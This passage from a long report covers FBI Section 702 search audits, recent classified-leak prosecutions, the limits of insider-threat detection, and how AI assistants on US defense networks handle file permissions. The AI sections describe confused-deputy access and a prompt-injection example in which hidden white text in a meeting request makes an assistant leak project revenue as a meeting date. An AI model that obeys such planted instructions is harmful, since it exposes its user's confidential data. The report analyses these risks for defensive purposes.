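The high 2021 count makes the fall look larger than it otherwise would, because most of that year's increase came from batches of searches in one investigation of foreign hackers who were trying to compromise American infrastructure. But the 2022 count was also 86 percent below the 2020 count, so the end of that investigation cannot explain the whole decline.

Most of the early decline probably came from the new default. The court compared three months after the change with three months earlier in 2021, found a "precipitous decline", and thought the default was the only apparent explanation. Much of the reduction, then, came from searches that employees had never meant to run on this data. Ending these accidental searches would also have improved the violation rate, even if employees' judgment had stayed the same.

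The later improvement is better evidence that the purpose checks work. The default had already changed by 2022, but 3.1 percent of reviewed searches still failed the standard that year. The rate then fell below 1 percent as the FBI tightened its rules on reasons and approvals. The inspector general thought the written reasons had probably helped by making employees think about the standard before each search. But the FBI introduced training, penalties and approvals over the same few years, so nobody can measure the effect of each change separately.

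These figures also depend on what auditors can detect. The inspector general relied on the Justice Department lawyers' judgments and did not review individual searches. The lawyers worked from search logs, approval forms and users' answers to their questions. This works well for finding typing errors and weak reasons, but a false reason that fits the employee's assignment would be much harder to spot. The compliance rate is therefore strong evidence that confused employees now make fewer mistakes, but weaker evidence about dishonest ones. At the NSA, several people who had looked up their partners went undetected until they confessed.

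Employees may also be avoiding searches they ought to run. FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that the bureau could miss threats because searches were discouraged by paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment, which some employees called "FISA jail". None of the interviewed employees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, though several had heard of colleagues who were. The FBI's auditors built a training tool that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk, but some witnesses feared that even this would discourage proper searches. According to Reason, the oversight board also said employees might be too cautious. Nobody has measured how often employees with good grounds for a search decide against it.

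### Searches that escaped the count

Part of the disagreement over these numbers is about what counts as a search. The published totals leave out repeated searches for the same term, while the audit of 9,089 searches may include them. The two figures also cover different months. Even if repeats explained the whole gap between 9,089 and 5,518, they would not come close to explaining the drop of more than 99 percent since 2020.

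The official count also misses searches for Americans that users labeled as foreign. In 2021 Justice Department lawyers found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches, and over 90 percent were of this kind. After the 2024 act, the lawyers reviewed 10,667 searches labeled as foreign, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, and found 64 that concerned Americans. The reviews covered only two or three months at each office, so over a full year these offices might add a few hundred searches to the official total. That would noticeably raise the count of 5,518 but would not change the overall trend.

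A filter in the FBI's main system let users open a list of people who had been in contact with a target, pick one and read that person's communications. The system did not record this as a search or ask for a reason, so an unknown number of searches are missing from its records. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024 and concluded that each use of it was a separate search. They thought most uses had probably met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed a search the user had already made. But searches for Americans through the filter had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping.

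In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), a critic of the program, said that the number of these searches and their rate of violations remain unknown. The objection is sound, so the 98.6 percent compliance rate covers only searches the FBI recorded and labeled as concerning Americans. The filter is a less convincing explanation for the long decline, because the court saw the number of searches drop soon after the default changed in 2021.

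The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with the usual prompts and records. The count now included searches that had previously been left out, which may explain part of its rise of about a third in 2025. The official statistics describe that year's figure as having "slightly increased", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

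The filter problem apparently continued. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court issued an opinion that the government has kept secret. The American Prospect (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reported that the court had ordered intelligence agencies to rebuild their filter tools to comply with the rules for searches about Americans. In remarks printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Senator Wyden, a Democrat who has read the opinion, cited press reports that the administration was appealing the ruling. Later, in a June letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. Without the opinion, outsiders can't tell whether the recent compliance rates include the searches that concerned the court.

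### The law and the rules in December 2026

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the searches have not stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorizations remain in force until they expire, and that the statute's rules and the court's oversight still apply to them. The court reportedly approved the program for one year in March 2026, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

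FBI employees therefore still have to choose to include Section 702 data, write a reason and get approval before they search for an American. The 2024 act also required the Justice Department to audit every such search, but set that requirement to expire by April 20, 2026, so the audits may not continue. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General urged the department's lawyers to keep doing them, partly because the FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies.

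In April 2026 the House passed a three-year FISA renewal with tougher criminal penalties for abuse and a new requirement for written statements, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill did not become law. In November some members of both parties wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress took office, but as of November 18 they had not decided whether to do so.

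The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search surveillance data for an American. The EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress that month to require a warrant or another court order. Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami in 2011 on his way to join a terrorist group, and a federal district court later held that FBI searches in his case violated the Fourth Amendment (The Intercept, 2025). An appeals court heard arguments in the case in 2026.

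If searches required a warrant, a judge outside the FBI would hear the reason and decide before anyone saw the results. This would address the weakness of having FBI attorneys approve their colleagues' requests, with software that requires only the user's statement that they did. But agents often search for an American to find out why a foreign target has contacted that person, and at that stage they may have a legitimate reason to look without enough evidence for a warrant.

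## Asif Rahman, Nathan Laatsch and Ian Brinksman: leak cases under closer monitoring

The lawyers who audited FBI searches used records of who had searched for what. Leak investigators use similar records to trace a published secret back to the people who opened it. Agencies now keep far better records than the Army kept in Iraq in 2010, and three cases since 2024 give some idea of how useful they are. Asif Rahman and Nathan Laatsch have pleaded guilty. Ian Brinksman has not stood trial, and all claims about his alleged leaks remain accusations.

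| | Rahman | Laatsch | Brinksman (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | CIA analyst | IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division | Developer for a CIA contractor |
| Access | Top Secret and SCI | Top Secret and special access programs | Top Secret and SCI |
| What exposed him | Logs of who had opened and printed two published documents | A tip about his email offering secrets to a foreign government | Logs that matched reports he had opened with published articles |
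| First known act to arrest | Five to eight months | About three months | About seven months |

### Rahman: identified within three weeks

Rahman joined the CIA in 2016. On October 17, 2024, he printed two Top Secret documents and sent them to people not entitled to see them, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*. The documents were about Israel's plans to strike Iran, and by the next day they were on social media. A grand jury indicted Rahman on November 7, and FBI agents arrested him on November 12 as he arrived for work in Cambodia, where he was posted to the US embassy.

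The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution* explains that the software displaying the documents created a unique web address each time someone opened one, and recorded the user. The Intercept's *Israel Delayed Its Attack on Iran Due to CIA Leak, Prosecutors Allege* (2024) quotes prosecutors telling the court that only one user in the entire government had opened both documents in the leaked format before they appeared online, and had also printed both. Rahman had taken the documents less than a day after analysts created them, so few other people had had time to read them.

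The same logs apparently had not exposed Rahman earlier. In his plea, he admitted that he had taken home five other classified documents in the spring of 2024 and ten more in the autumn, and had shared what he learned from them. Prosecutors had not mentioned these disclosures before, and the subjects and recipients are still secret. CIA analysts print classified documents for ordinary reasons, so the log entries may have looked routine.

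Prosecutors also said that at the time of the leak Rahman still had 1.5 gigabytes of classified CIA data, although his authorization for it had expired four years earlier. A routine comparison of stored files with current authorizations could have caught this without anyone having to guess whether he was a leaker.

Rahman's lawyers described his CIA record as spotless. They said that a family loss and the war in Gaza had revived his trauma from a year in Baghdad, according to The Intercept's *Feds Seek “Unprecedented” Sentence Boost for CIA Leaker* (2025). Rahman told the judge he had thought he was protecting Americans.

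Prosecutors said the leak had made Israel delay its strike, which it carried out on October 26. The CIA's deputy director wrote that some of the damage was exceptionally grave, while the defense replied that nothing in the classified filings showed any actual harm. Prosecutors asked for much more than the sentencing guideline range of 63 to 78 months. In June 2025 the judge imposed 37 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to over three years in prison*.

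### Laatsch: an employee of the office that looks for insiders

Laatsch became a civilian employee of the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. He worked with its Insider Threat Division, which tries to detect people who misuse their access. JNS reported that his access included special access programs, which cover some of the government's most restricted information.

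In early 2025 Laatsch sent an email that criticized the Trump administration and offered classified information to a "friendly foreign government". ClearanceJobs, citing *The Washington Post*, identified the country as Germany. The FBI began investigating that March, after a tip. Laatsch then copied classified material at work for an undercover FBI agent he believed represented that country. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*, the FBI had arranged a dead drop, a hidden place to leave the material, so that agents could intercept it. Agents arrested Laatsch on May 29, 2025, after he used the dead drop.

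Laatsch pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026 (ALXnow, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). He faces up to life in prison, with sentencing due in January 2027 (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*).

According to the public accounts, the tip started the case against Laatsch. They do not mention an alert from his own agency's monitoring, and without the email he might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Insider-threat programs are also run by cleared insiders, whose clearances are no better evidence of trustworthiness than anyone else's. Having a separate office monitor the insider-threat staff is worthwhile, but people with clearances will run that office too.

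### Brinksman: five reports and five articles

Brinksman worked for the CIA from 2020 and became a systems developer for one of its contractors in 2022. The FBI arrested him on October 23, 2026, after a referral from the CIA. The head of the Justice Department's National Security Division said in the department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) that Brinksman had "reached far outside his own duties" to obtain secrets for a romantic partner who he knew would publish them.

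The partner is reportedly Aída Chávez, a journalist who runs the newsletter *Capital & Empire*. An FBI affidavit alleges that Brinksman opened five classified reports unrelated to his work between March and October 2026, and that matching information appeared in five of Chávez's articles. The articles covered subjects such as the risk of civil war in Israel and Israeli pressure to resume the war on Iran. According to *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026), the articles appeared between March 11 and October 5.

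Investigators checked who had opened the reports and then who had visited the newsletter from the government facility. At most six people had visited it, and Brinksman was the only one they linked to all five reports and all five articles, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Brinksman had told a friend that he was dating a journalist and helping her start a publication, so he had an innocent reason to read all her articles. The FBI also found more than 800 calls or attempted calls between the two in 2026, nearly three a day, so they would often have spoken on the day he opened a report even if he never discussed the reports with her.

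The more telling allegation is that he opened all five reports without needing any of them for his work. Its strength as evidence depends on how many other reports he opened. A match with all five articles would be very hard to explain by chance if he opened only a handful outside his duties, but he might well have opened those five anyway if he habitually read hundreds of reports about Israel and Iran.

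At a hearing on October 27, an FBI agent could not say whether the articles had drawn on more than one source, or whether the couple had called each other more often on the days of the alleged leaks. Prosecutors acknowledged that agents had found no paper copies of classified documents at Brinksman's home. *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release* (Poulson, 2026) reported that prosecutors had yet to present direct evidence that Brinksman passed on classified information. But prosecutors said they had only just begun searching his devices, so stronger evidence may still emerge.

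Magistrate Judge William Porter ordered Brinksman's release that day, and a second judge, Anthony Trenga, upheld the order. By October 30 Brinksman was living in his mother's custody under electronic monitoring and had lost his job, according to *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (Gosztola, 2026). The judges were deciding whether he might flee or reveal more secrets before trial, so their rulings are weak evidence of whether he is guilty.

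### Why predicting a leak produces mostly false alarms

In all three cases, the known investigation began after the man had leaked or offered to leak. Software that records every document a person opens can't identify leakers in advance, mainly because leakers are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag honest people.

Suppose a network has a million users, ten of whom are leakers. A detector checks everyone's activity once. It catches 99 percent of the leakers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest users.

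- True alarms: 99 percent of 10 leakers, or about 10 people
- False alarms: 1 percent of 999,990 honest users, or about 10,000 people

The chance that a flagged person is a leaker is the number of true alarms divided by all alarms:

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001

About one flagged person in a thousand is a leaker, compared with one in 100,000 users overall, so a flag is useful information. But if clearing each flagged person took a full day, one investigator would need about 40 years to get through the list. If the detector ran every week, it would also keep adding new false alarms.

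For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest user in 100,000. Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more leakers, especially analysts like Rahman, whose reading looks like their normal work.

A second detector helps more if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If that were so, and it checked only the flagged users with the same accuracy, about 100 honest people and nearly all ten leakers would still be flagged. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, an employee covering for a sick colleague may work late, open unfamiliar folders and download more than usual, triggering several alarms for the same innocent reason.

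The number of false alarms an agency can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Suspending 10,000 accounts would disrupt much of its work and treat thousands of honest people as suspects. Asking 10,000 people over a year why they needed a file would be much less disruptive, but someone who knows their work would have to read the answers. Such a question might have exposed Teixeira, but a leaker whose duties cover the subject could answer it easily.

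### How quickly a list of suspects shrinks

After a leak, investigators know which documents came out and roughly when. They can begin with the people who opened those documents, instead of having to judge whether any of a million people might be a leaker.

Suppose that 10,000 of the million users, or 1 percent, opened each leaked report. If opening one report were unrelated to opening another, about 1 percent of the first report's readers, or 100 honest users, would also have opened the second. Each further report would divide that number by 100 again.

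This assumption is unrealistic, because people who work on the same subject read the same reports. Suppose instead that each report still has 10,000 readers, but they include members of a team of 200 specialists who each open 80 percent of the reports on the subject.

| Leaked reports | Honest users who opened all of them, if habits are unrelated | Honest users who opened all of them, with 200 specialists |
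|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | About 225 |
| 3 | 1 | About 103 |
| 4 | 0.01 | About 82 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | About 66 |

If users' reading habits are unrelated, the chance that even one honest user opened all five reports is only about one in 10,000, so anyone who did is a very strong suspect. When the specialists are included, about 66 honest people opened all five, and checking who opened further reports on the same subject would rule out few of them. A leaker on the specialist team would therefore be hard to distinguish from colleagues, while a developer or technician who had opened all five would stand out. This is why prosecutors stress that the reports were outside Brinksman's duties.

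Investigators can shorten the list further with evidence that has little to do with reading habits. The FBI arrested Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, in 2017 for leaking a report to a news outlet. An audit found that six people had printed it. Only Winner's email showed contact with the outlet, according to Fortune (2017). In Rahman's case, investigators used the printing records, the format of the documents and the few hours in which he could have taken them.

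The method can also point to the wrong person. It assumes that a single leaker opened every document through their own account, but Snowden also used a colleague's account. A reporter may also have two sources who each supplied some of the documents. Neither source would then have opened all of them, and an honest specialist who had opened them all could be the only name on the list. Investigators therefore also need evidence that the suspect passed the information on.

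Identifying leakers quickly may deter some others, but nobody can count how many. Rahman and Laatsch presumably knew that their agencies kept logs, since every cleared employee receives training on this, but that knowledge did not stop them.

### What continuous vetting and insider-threat programs can detect

Continuous vetting automatically checks criminal, terrorism, financial and other databases for warning signs in a person's life outside the network. Investigators used to reexamine people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten, so a new arrest or a large debt could go unnoticed for years. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting.

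Little of what is publicly known about the three men would have appeared in those databases before their arrests. Rahman had no criminal record, and court databases do not record a family loss or distress over a war. Laatsch's email expressed a political opinion that millions of Americans share, and only his offer of secrets made it a security matter. Brinksman's relationship with a journalist was lawful. Continuous vetting is better at detecting problems such as debts or arrests, which may suggest that a person is unreliable or vulnerable to pressure.

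The insider-threat programs that agencies set up after Manning's leaks monitor conduct at work. Since 2016, companies with cleared employees have also had to run them. An alert usually goes to an analyst, who may check the person's assignment, speak to a supervisor or refer the matter to investigators. The CIA made a referral in Brinksman's case, but officials have not said whether an unusual search or the published articles prompted it.

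These three prosecutions are a poor measure of how well either system works. If an alert leads an agency to suspend someone's access before a leak, there may be no crime to prosecute and the public may never hear of it. A fair assessment would need to count those cases and the honest employees who lost access because of a false alarm.

Most of the official evidence, such as GAO's finding about missed assessments at the Defense Department, shows whether agencies followed instructions. It is good reason to doubt that the programs are complete, but it doesn't show how many leakers a complete program would catch. Agencies do not appear to publish the most useful figures, such as the share of alerts that lead to a confirmed case or the share of known leakers whom a program had already flagged.

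Academic researchers rarely have access to logs from classified networks. Many test their detectors on artificial records from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division. These records simulate an organization's computer activity and include invented malicious insiders. One widely used version has 70 such insiders among 1,000 users. With the error rates in the earlier example, a detector would flag about 69 of the insiders and 9 honest users, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be correct. On the network with ten leakers among a million users, about one in a thousand of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

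## AI assistants on US military and intelligence networks

Investigators could trace Rahman's leak because a log tied each document to the person who opened it. AI assistants can open documents on a person's behalf, which complicates such records. The assistants now spreading through the US government run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer typed requests. The Defense Department has offered these assistants for unclassified work since December 2025 and also runs them on classified networks.

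### GenAI.mil and unclassified work

More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models through GenAI.mil, a Defense Department web portal. It opened with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Employees may use the portal for sensitive unclassified work, such as planning and logistics, but not for classified documents.

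By early July the portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September an official again gave the figure as 1.7 million, and told a conference that about half a million of those users used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That total was probably out of date, because more than 2 million people reportedly used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

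Employees also use the portal to build AI agents, language models that can use tools such as file search, email and databases on a user's behalf. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office counted hundreds of thousands of them in June (CDAO, 2026). But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September one official complained that government systems offered no way to build agents or to use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. The office and the official probably mean different things by "agent". Many of the agents in the office's count may be little more than saved instructions and files that cannot act outside the portal.

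### Commercial models on classified networks

The Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A wider Marine Corps license took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the service opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

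The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Having so many systems was inconvenient, but a person who wanted data from all of them would normally have needed an account on each.

Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial model on the military's classified networks. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's technology chief told reporters, including Vincent, that by September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear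 whether the replacements were adequate, though the reports they cited of trouble removing Claude dated from March. According to Harper, the Pentagon plans to put leading commercial models on SIPRNet, on JWICS and in special access programs.

Intelligence agencies have disclosed less about their own assistants. The NSA's cybersecurity chief said AI tools could speed up work that takes analysts days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The CIA has also turned its digital innovation office into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which handles cybersecurity and data infrastructure (SC Media, 2026, *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum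 computing*). These statements do not specify which databases an assistant may search, or for whom.

### What is public about permission checks

GenAI.mil is the easiest case to assess. Its assistants can search documents that users supply, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Users could already open the files they upload. Since June, the assistants have also been able to search a library of more than 50,000 defense policy documents, as CDAO announced. The portal's security authorization, Impact Level 5, covers the environment that stores and processes the data but does not determine which employees may see which files.

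ChatGPT on the portal lets users build custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant set up with particular instructions and files. If an employee loads a file into a custom GPT and shares that GPT with colleagues, those colleagues may learn what the file contains even if they don't have permission to open it. Officials do not appear to have explained how the portal handles this.

Even less is public about classified systems. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that in April GenAI.mil could not search classified databases, but products from Palantir, Scale AI and Ask Sage could. A Pentagon official told the journalist that the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels, but declined to discuss their architecture. Officials have publicized Maven's speed and number of users, but apparently not how its language models take account of which compartments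 each user can access. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a description of access controls could help someone get around them.

A lawsuit by The Intercept forced the release of some military AI contracts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in one heavily redacted document, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said that this was a draft and that the signed contract left the phrase out. A government lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. A model that rarely refused would be less likely to turn down a suspicious request, so preventing misuse would depend more on the permission check.

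### What an assistant changes for a cleared insider

Manning used Wget because a quarter of a million cables were too many to download by hand. An analyst with an AI assistant could ask for a two-page summary of the cables' reporting on corruption among allied leaders. The assistant would find and combine the relevant passages, and the analyst could print the summary or memorize its main points. An alarm that counted downloads would detect nothing unusual.

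A summary would not suit every leaker. The documents that Manning and Snowden released persuaded readers partly because they were originals. A summary may contain mistakes, and officials can dismiss it as a fabrication. A summary would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service that already trusts its source, or to someone like Teixeira, who began by typing out paragraphs for his friends.

Assistants could also make some misuse easier to notice. A file server records that an account opened a report, but a typed question, such as a technician's request for the latest estimate of Ukrainian losses, often shows a reviewer what the person wanted to know. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories. According to German, however, secure systems for classified work often delete questions and answers at the end of a session so that secrets do not remain in the software's memory. An agency can still keep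 a protected copy for auditors if it plans for one.

Leak investigations could become harder even with complete logs. In the earlier example of five leaked reports, almost certainly no honest user had opened all of them if reading habits were unrelated. Suppose that assistants instead draw on each report in answers to 10 percent of the million users, most of whom never open the report itself:

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

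The log would now list about ten honest people alongside the leaker. Investigators could separate the reports a person opened from those software retrieved, but the leaker might have learned the secret from either kind.

An assistant might run dozens of searches of Section 702 surveillance data to answer one question. If Justice Department lawyers treated these searches as they treated the FBI's filter tool, each one would have to meet the legal standard.

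### Three ways to connect an assistant to secret files

Many assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* to draw on an organization's files. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user types a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model with the question. The model writes its answer from this material. This process does not retrain the model, so the passages need not remain in it afterward.

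With *per-user retrieval*, the software searches only what the requester may open. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs an AI infrastructure company, gave German the example of an Iraq analyst who asks for the real names of secret sources in Asia. If the analyst's library holds only documents for work on Iraq, the search finds no such names, so the model never receives them, however the request is worded. But the library may also lack a report from another region that would have helped the analyst, which is the problem that led agencies to share more after 2001.

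With *shared-account retrieval*, the assistant has one account that can open everything, and the agency relies on the model or a filter to withhold what the requester should not see. Engineers may prefer this design because it avoids matching the permission systems of several databases. It makes the assistant a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. A user could get material they are not authorized to see by asking the assistant a question, without having to persuade a colleague to lend them a certificate, as Snowden did.

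The third approach is to train the model on documents from many offices, usually by *fine-tuning*, which means further training an existing model on an organization's own files. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft explain in *Position* (2025) why file permissions then stop working. A model fine-tuned on personnel records might reveal a pay policy to someone outside the personnel office, word for word or in paraphrase. A filter on the model's answers cannot trace a statement to the training document it came from.

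Engineers can use differential privacy to limit how much any single record affects the model. But an organization's secrets often appear in many related records, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting whole groups of records this way would make the model too weak to be useful.

| Design | What limits the answer | What the database's own log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user retrieval | The requester's permissions | The requester's account |
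| Shared-account retrieval | The model's instructions or a filter | The assistant's account |
| Training on mixed documents | The choice of who may use the model | Nothing, because the model opens no file |

In March 2026, Pentagon officials were discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, which models had previously been allowed to read but not learn from, according to The Decoder. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place in a secure data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it.

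These precautions protect secrets from the companies and the public but do much less to keep a cleared Iraq analyst from learning about sources in China. The plan may be moving slowly, because the department cannot use commercial data centers to train on classified data and has asked Congress to fund its own, according to Harper.

### Three users and four documents

Bhatt and colleagues propose that an assistant should use a piece of content only if everyone involved in the interaction is authorized to see it. Suppose that three people work in the same building. Ana is an analyst who covers Iraq, Ben is an analyst who covers shipping, and Cole is a technician. Their office holds four documents with these permissions:

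| Document | Ana | Ben | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Report on shipping in the Gulf | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Report on an Iraqi militia | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Record of network faults | No | No | Yes |

When one person uses the assistant alone, the rule gives the same result as per-user retrieval. When other people will read the answer, the software may use only the documents that all of them can open:

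| People involved | Documents the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Ben | 1 and 2 |
| Cole | 1 and 4 |
| Ana and Ben | 1 and 2 |
| Cole with Ana, Ben or both | 1 |

Ben's permissions matter when Ana writes to him because he could otherwise use her assistant to reach her files. The Microsoft researchers describe an attack in which a sender emails a meeting request containing a hidden instruction, for instance in white text on a white background. It directs the recipient's assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions of dollars and use that number as the day of the month for the meeting. The assistant drafts a reply suggesting May 7, and the recipient approves it without realizing it reveals that the project's revenue is $7 million.

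Software that scans for hidden instructions will miss some of them, and a filter is unlikely to flag a date. The rule keeps the revenue document from reaching the model because the sender is not allowed to open it. The assistant can make an exception if the user explicitly agrees to share the document. Need-to-know works similarly for paper files.

The rule is stricter for fine-tuning, because any answer might draw on any of the training documents. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may open every document in its training data. In the example, nobody could use a model trained on all four documents. The office would have to choose between these models:

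| Training documents | Who may use the model | Permitted pairs of user and document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben and Cole | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ana and Ben | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Ana | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 1 and 4 | Cole | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Counting pairs favors the model trained on documents 1 and 2, which balances the number of users against the amount of material. Finding the best combination can take far too long in a large organization, so Microsoft's commercial product uses a shortcut. It takes each distinct list of permitted readers as a possible group, collects every document that the whole group is allowed to open, and then adds anyone else who is allowed to open all of those documents.

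If Ana wanted to write to Cole, the assistant could not use the model trained on documents 1 and 2, because Cole is not allowed to open the shipping report. It would have to use a model trained only on the building notice, or a general model trained on no private data.

On a network with many compartments, few people may be authorized to see the same large set of documents. Under the rule, a fine-tuned model would then have either few users or little secret training material. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described a similar dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but with too little material the assistant cannot do its job. Per-user retrieval suits such a network better because the software can choose different documents for each request.

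### When the permissions are wrong

Now suppose an administrator sets up Cole's account the way the Air Force set up Teixeira's, so that it can open the militia report although his repair work doesn't require it. The rule would let Cole's assistant find and summarize the report, and let Ana's assistant include details from it in a message to him. If Ana had written the message herself, she might have wondered why a technician needed those details.

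Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and someone must find and correct the errors. Their rule guarantees only that an assistant will not exceed the permissions on the list. The cable database on SIPRNet had no password, so an assistant that followed the rule would have searched every cable on Manning's behalf. The rule would also fail if someone used a borrowed credential.

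Assistants can make old permission mistakes more dangerous. A user once had to know that a badly protected folder existed, or come across it. With an assistant, a question on the right subject is enough to bring up its contents. Bhatt and colleagues cite a report that some companies found Microsoft's Copilot assistant could let employees read personnel documents and the chief executive's emails. Agencies could reduce this risk by checking who can open which files before they connect an assistant, although the NSA's trouble counting its privileged users suggests this would be slow.

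Even correct permissions do not prevent *aggregation*, in which several pieces of information reveal more together than any of them does alone. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items for this reason. The Microsoft rule checks each document separately. Ben might be allowed to read ten reports on ship movements, fuel deliveries and canceled leave, and an assistant could combine them into an accurate forecast of a secret operation. An analyst could do the same by hand, but it might take a week, and the analyst might recognize that the result needed more protection. To catch this automatically, software would have to assess how sensitive the answer is as well as check the permissions on its sources.

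The Pentagon plans to test AI for judging how sensitive information is. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). A small deployment is due to begin within six months. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which are the first rulings on whether information should be classified and at what level. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use.

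The present system has outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to an Air Force notice. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce errors and help information reach people who need it. He also warned that it could produce mistakes faster, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from separately declassified items.

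Classification errors would also affect any assistant that relied on the labels. If the new system labeled a Top Secret detail as Secret, an assistant on SIPRNet could include it in an answer to anyone whose account could open the document, even if they had asked about something else.

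## Tests of whether AI agents respect a user's permissions

When an AI assistant searches secret files through a single account with broad access, the model or the software around it has to detect when a user requests information they aren't permitted to see. Researchers have begun to measure how well models do this, using invented companies and public databases instead of classified networks.

The problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user told the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

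An AI agent can make the same mistake in many more ways, because people can ask it for almost anything in ordinary language. It also reads documents that other people wrote, which may contain requests too.

### What the model learns about the user

A model must identify a user before it can respect that user's permissions. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four related open-source programs, called runtimes or harnesses, that connect language models to chat channels and tools: OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw. A runtime passes each message to the model and carries out the model's tool calls, such as reading a file or sending an email.

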